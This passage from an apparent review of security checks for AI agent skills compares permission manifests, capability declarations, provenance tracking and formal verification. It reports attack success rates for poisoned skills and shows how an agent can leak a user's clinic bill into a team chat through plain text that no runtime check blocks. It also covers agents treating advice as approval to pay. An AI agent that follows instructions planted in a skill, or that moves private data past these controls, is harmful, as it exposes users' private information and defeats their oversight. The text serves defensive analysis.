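| Attack succeeded, blunt instruction | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Agent completed the user's task | 87.1% | 80.6% |

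Only Codex completed fewer tasks, 32 of 41 instead of 40. Token use rose by 24.7% on average. Codex took nearly twice as long per run because it made new plans after each refusal. Claude Code often stopped after a refusal, so it finished sooner.

Every request for the user's permission was approved automatically, so an attentive user might prevent more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests themselves after studying the clean versions of the skills, and a hurried skill author would probably write less precise ones.

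Many of the remaining attacks needed only permissions the skill already had. An email skill, for example, needs permission to send email, and that permission also covers messages the user never requested. Pan and colleagues suggest narrower permissions that specify which addresses a skill may contact. This wouldn't protect the clinic bill, because the posting skill is supposed to contact the team's chat.

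The tests altered one skill at a time and did not examine combinations. SkillGuard builds one policy for the whole session from the manifests of all the loaded skills. As Pan and colleagues describe it, an action can pass if it matches any permission in that policy. Loading the posting skill could therefore let a script in the expenses skill send data, unless the posting skill's permission has a limit that prevents this.

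SkillFortify's approach is to confine each skill to its own declaration. For each of eight resources, including files and the network, a skill declares one of four levels of access: none, read, write or admin. Before installation, SkillFortify works out what the package's commands and code require and checks that

*required level ≤ declared level*

for every resource. If the expenses skill declares no network access but `add_totals.py` contains an upload command, the skill fails. This gives some force to the line `network: none` in a skill contract. The guarantee covers the operations that SkillFortify can extract from the package. Bhardwaj also describes a sandbox that would enforce the declared levels while a skill runs, but the current software doesn't include it.

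Suppose a runtime did enforce such limits perfectly, with a separate limit for each skill. The clinic bill could still reach the team:

| Step | Capability used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The expenses skill reads the bill | File reading, which it declared | Allowed |
| The model copies a line from the bill into the team update | None | Nothing to check |
| The posting skill sends the update | Network sending, which it declared | Allowed |

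The mistake happens in the middle row, where the model writes text without using a tool. Neither skill exceeds its limits, so the runtime has nothing to block.

Bhardwaj argues that two confined skills stay confined when an agent uses them together. This is correct in that their actions stay within the union of their declarations. But for these two skills, the union is *{file reading, network sending}*, the combination that makes the leak possible. Bhardwaj leaves the security of combinations to future work.

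### Tracking where data came from

A runtime could stop the leak if it knew that the team update contained something from the clinic bill. Besides the approval prompts mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues point to a method in which every piece of data carries a list of permitted uses. When data from several sources goes into one text, the text keeps only the uses that all its sources permit:

*uses(text) = uses(source₁) ∩ … ∩ uses(sourceₙ)*

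Suppose the agent may show the clinic bill to the user or include it in the expenses report, and may show the team calendar to the user or post it. If an update draws on both, the agent may only show it to the user, so the runtime blocks any attempt to post it. An update's permitted uses never grow as it draws on more sources, unlike the capabilities in an ordinary session, which can grow when a skill is added.

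The hard part is deciding which sources went into a text. In an ordinary program, software can follow data from one variable to the next, but a language model reads its whole context window and writes new words. The sentence "Sam was at the clinic again on Tuesday" may share no phrase with the bill it came from. The cautious approach is to assume that everything in the window influenced everything the model wrote afterwards, but then a single bill would prevent the agent from posting anything for the rest of the session, even an unrelated announcement.

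Wang and colleagues propose these measures without testing them, so it isn't clear how many leaks they would stop or how often they would interrupt harmless work. For a theoretical basis, Bhardwaj cites the *LLMbda Calculus*, a formal language for systems built around LLMs. Its designers proved a form of noninterference, which means that secret inputs can't influence public outputs. The leak violates this property, but the theorem applies only to systems expressed in that language.

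### Proving the runtime's limits

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, May 2026) treats the model as an adversary that may request any tool call at any time, rather than trying to predict its behavior. It uses a three-part argument to try to prove that the runtime will still carry out only declared kinds of action.

An analysis of a skill's scripts lists every effect they could have, assuming the worst wherever the code is unclear. In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages declared two capabilities, but the analysis found that its script also wrote files to a cache folder. The skill's author had to declare a third capability or change the script.

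Every tool call must then pass through a gate, a single function that accepts the call only if the skill has declared the capability the call needs.

Finally, a program searches possible sequences of tool calls for any change to the outside world that has no approved entry in the audit log. With *d* declared capabilities and *k* calls, there are *(d + 1)ᵏ* sequences, because each call can use any of the declared capabilities or an undeclared one. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸, or about 214 million, which a computer can search. Metere's example covers 100 calls, which requires a solver that can rule out many sequences at once. In longer sessions, the runtime has to keep checking the log.

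The released software is weaker than the theory. It analyzes scripts by matching text patterns, whereas the proof assumes an analysis that never misses an effect. It also checks sequences one by one, so it can't reach 100 calls in practice. Metere's definition of the property includes calls the runtime refuses, so the property can't hold for a model that may request anything. The argument does support the narrower and more useful claim that every action the runtime carries out stays within the declaration, as long as the runtime is correct.

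Metere does not cover the risk that the model may reveal sensitive information in a plain message. Such a message uses no tool and therefore no capability, so the proof holds even if the message contains the whole clinic bill. An agent that replies in a shared team channel could leak the bill this way. Metere assigns this risk to a separate scanner that looks for sensitive data. The paper also does not cover changes to the outside world between approval and action, or users who are pressured or tricked into approving a call.

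The same gap exists when the agent uses a declared tool. Metere claims that an agent can leak at most *log₂(d + 1)* bits per tool call, or one bit for a posting skill with one capability. But the formula covers only the model's choice of capability, not the text of the message, so one permitted call to `send_message` could leak every receipt in the folder.

Metere also claims that the method eliminates leakage of capabilities between skills. It does prevent the expenses skill from gaining the posting skill's permission to send. But in the running example, the expenses skill never needs that permission, because the model passes the information from one skill to the other.

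Verification could remove a useful safeguard, because once a skill has passed, the runtime no longer requires a person to approve its irreversible actions. If the posting skill passed, nobody would review its updates before they went out, even though the proof covers only whether the skill may post, not what it posts. Metere reports no tests of the method against attacks.

### Comparing the checks

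No study has run these checks on the same skills, and their percentages measure different things. Their rules can still be applied to the same cases. The table below does this for the leak and for the two forms of misplaced trust described earlier:

| Check | Receipt details enter a team update | A review skill endorses a harmful converter | The agent treats advice as approval to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
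| Per-skill scan | Passes both skills | May catch the converter | Passes both skills |
| SkillReact | Warns about the pooled capabilities | Responds only if the converter completes a new forbidden combination | May warn about credentials, but not about approval |
| KnotScryer | Flags the path if its summary is accurate | Has no policy for a mistaken review | Has no policy for missing approval |
| SkillGuard | Allows the post, or asks the user if the manifest requires it | Can block actions that no manifest permits | Asks the user if the manifest requires it |
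| Metere's method | Allows the post | Rejects the converter if its scripts exceed its declaration | Allows a declared payment |

Only SkillGuard can directly obtain the approval missing in the last column, by asking someone. This helps only if the question is informative. "Allow the agent to post to the team chat?" would look the same every week, and a user who has approved it fifty times will probably approve it again when the update mentions a clinic. A better prompt would show the text of the update and list the private files the agent had opened. The guard on single tool calls could also help, because it reads the message along with the user's request.

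Every warning takes the user's time, so false alarms add needless interruptions. File reading and network sending are each so common that a rule against combining them will mostly flag ordinary work. KnotScryer's extra conditions reduce these false alarms but cause it to miss some paths. SkillGuard also interrupts work by refusing steps that a task needs but the manifest omits, which probably explains much of Codex's lost work.

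All of these checks also depend on accurate descriptions of skills. SkillReact labels skills by matching text patterns, and its labels often differed from a language model's reading of the same skills. Two researchers labeled the skills for SkillGuard and agreed closely, but people can't review every skill that carefully in a registry of tens of thousands. A description can also be wrong without any bad intent, as Metere's cache folder shows.

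Descriptions also go out of date when a skill changes. SkillFortify can record a fingerprint of each installed package, so an installer can detect any change. Repeating the simpler checks after an update would take very little time, since SkillFortify scanned 540 skills in about 0.3 seconds. KnotScryer took 98 seconds to search 1,062 skills, not counting the time to summarise them or the language model's review of each path. A registry could easily run that search after every batch of updates, but the user's own agent, rather than the registry, has access to the list of skills that user has installed together.
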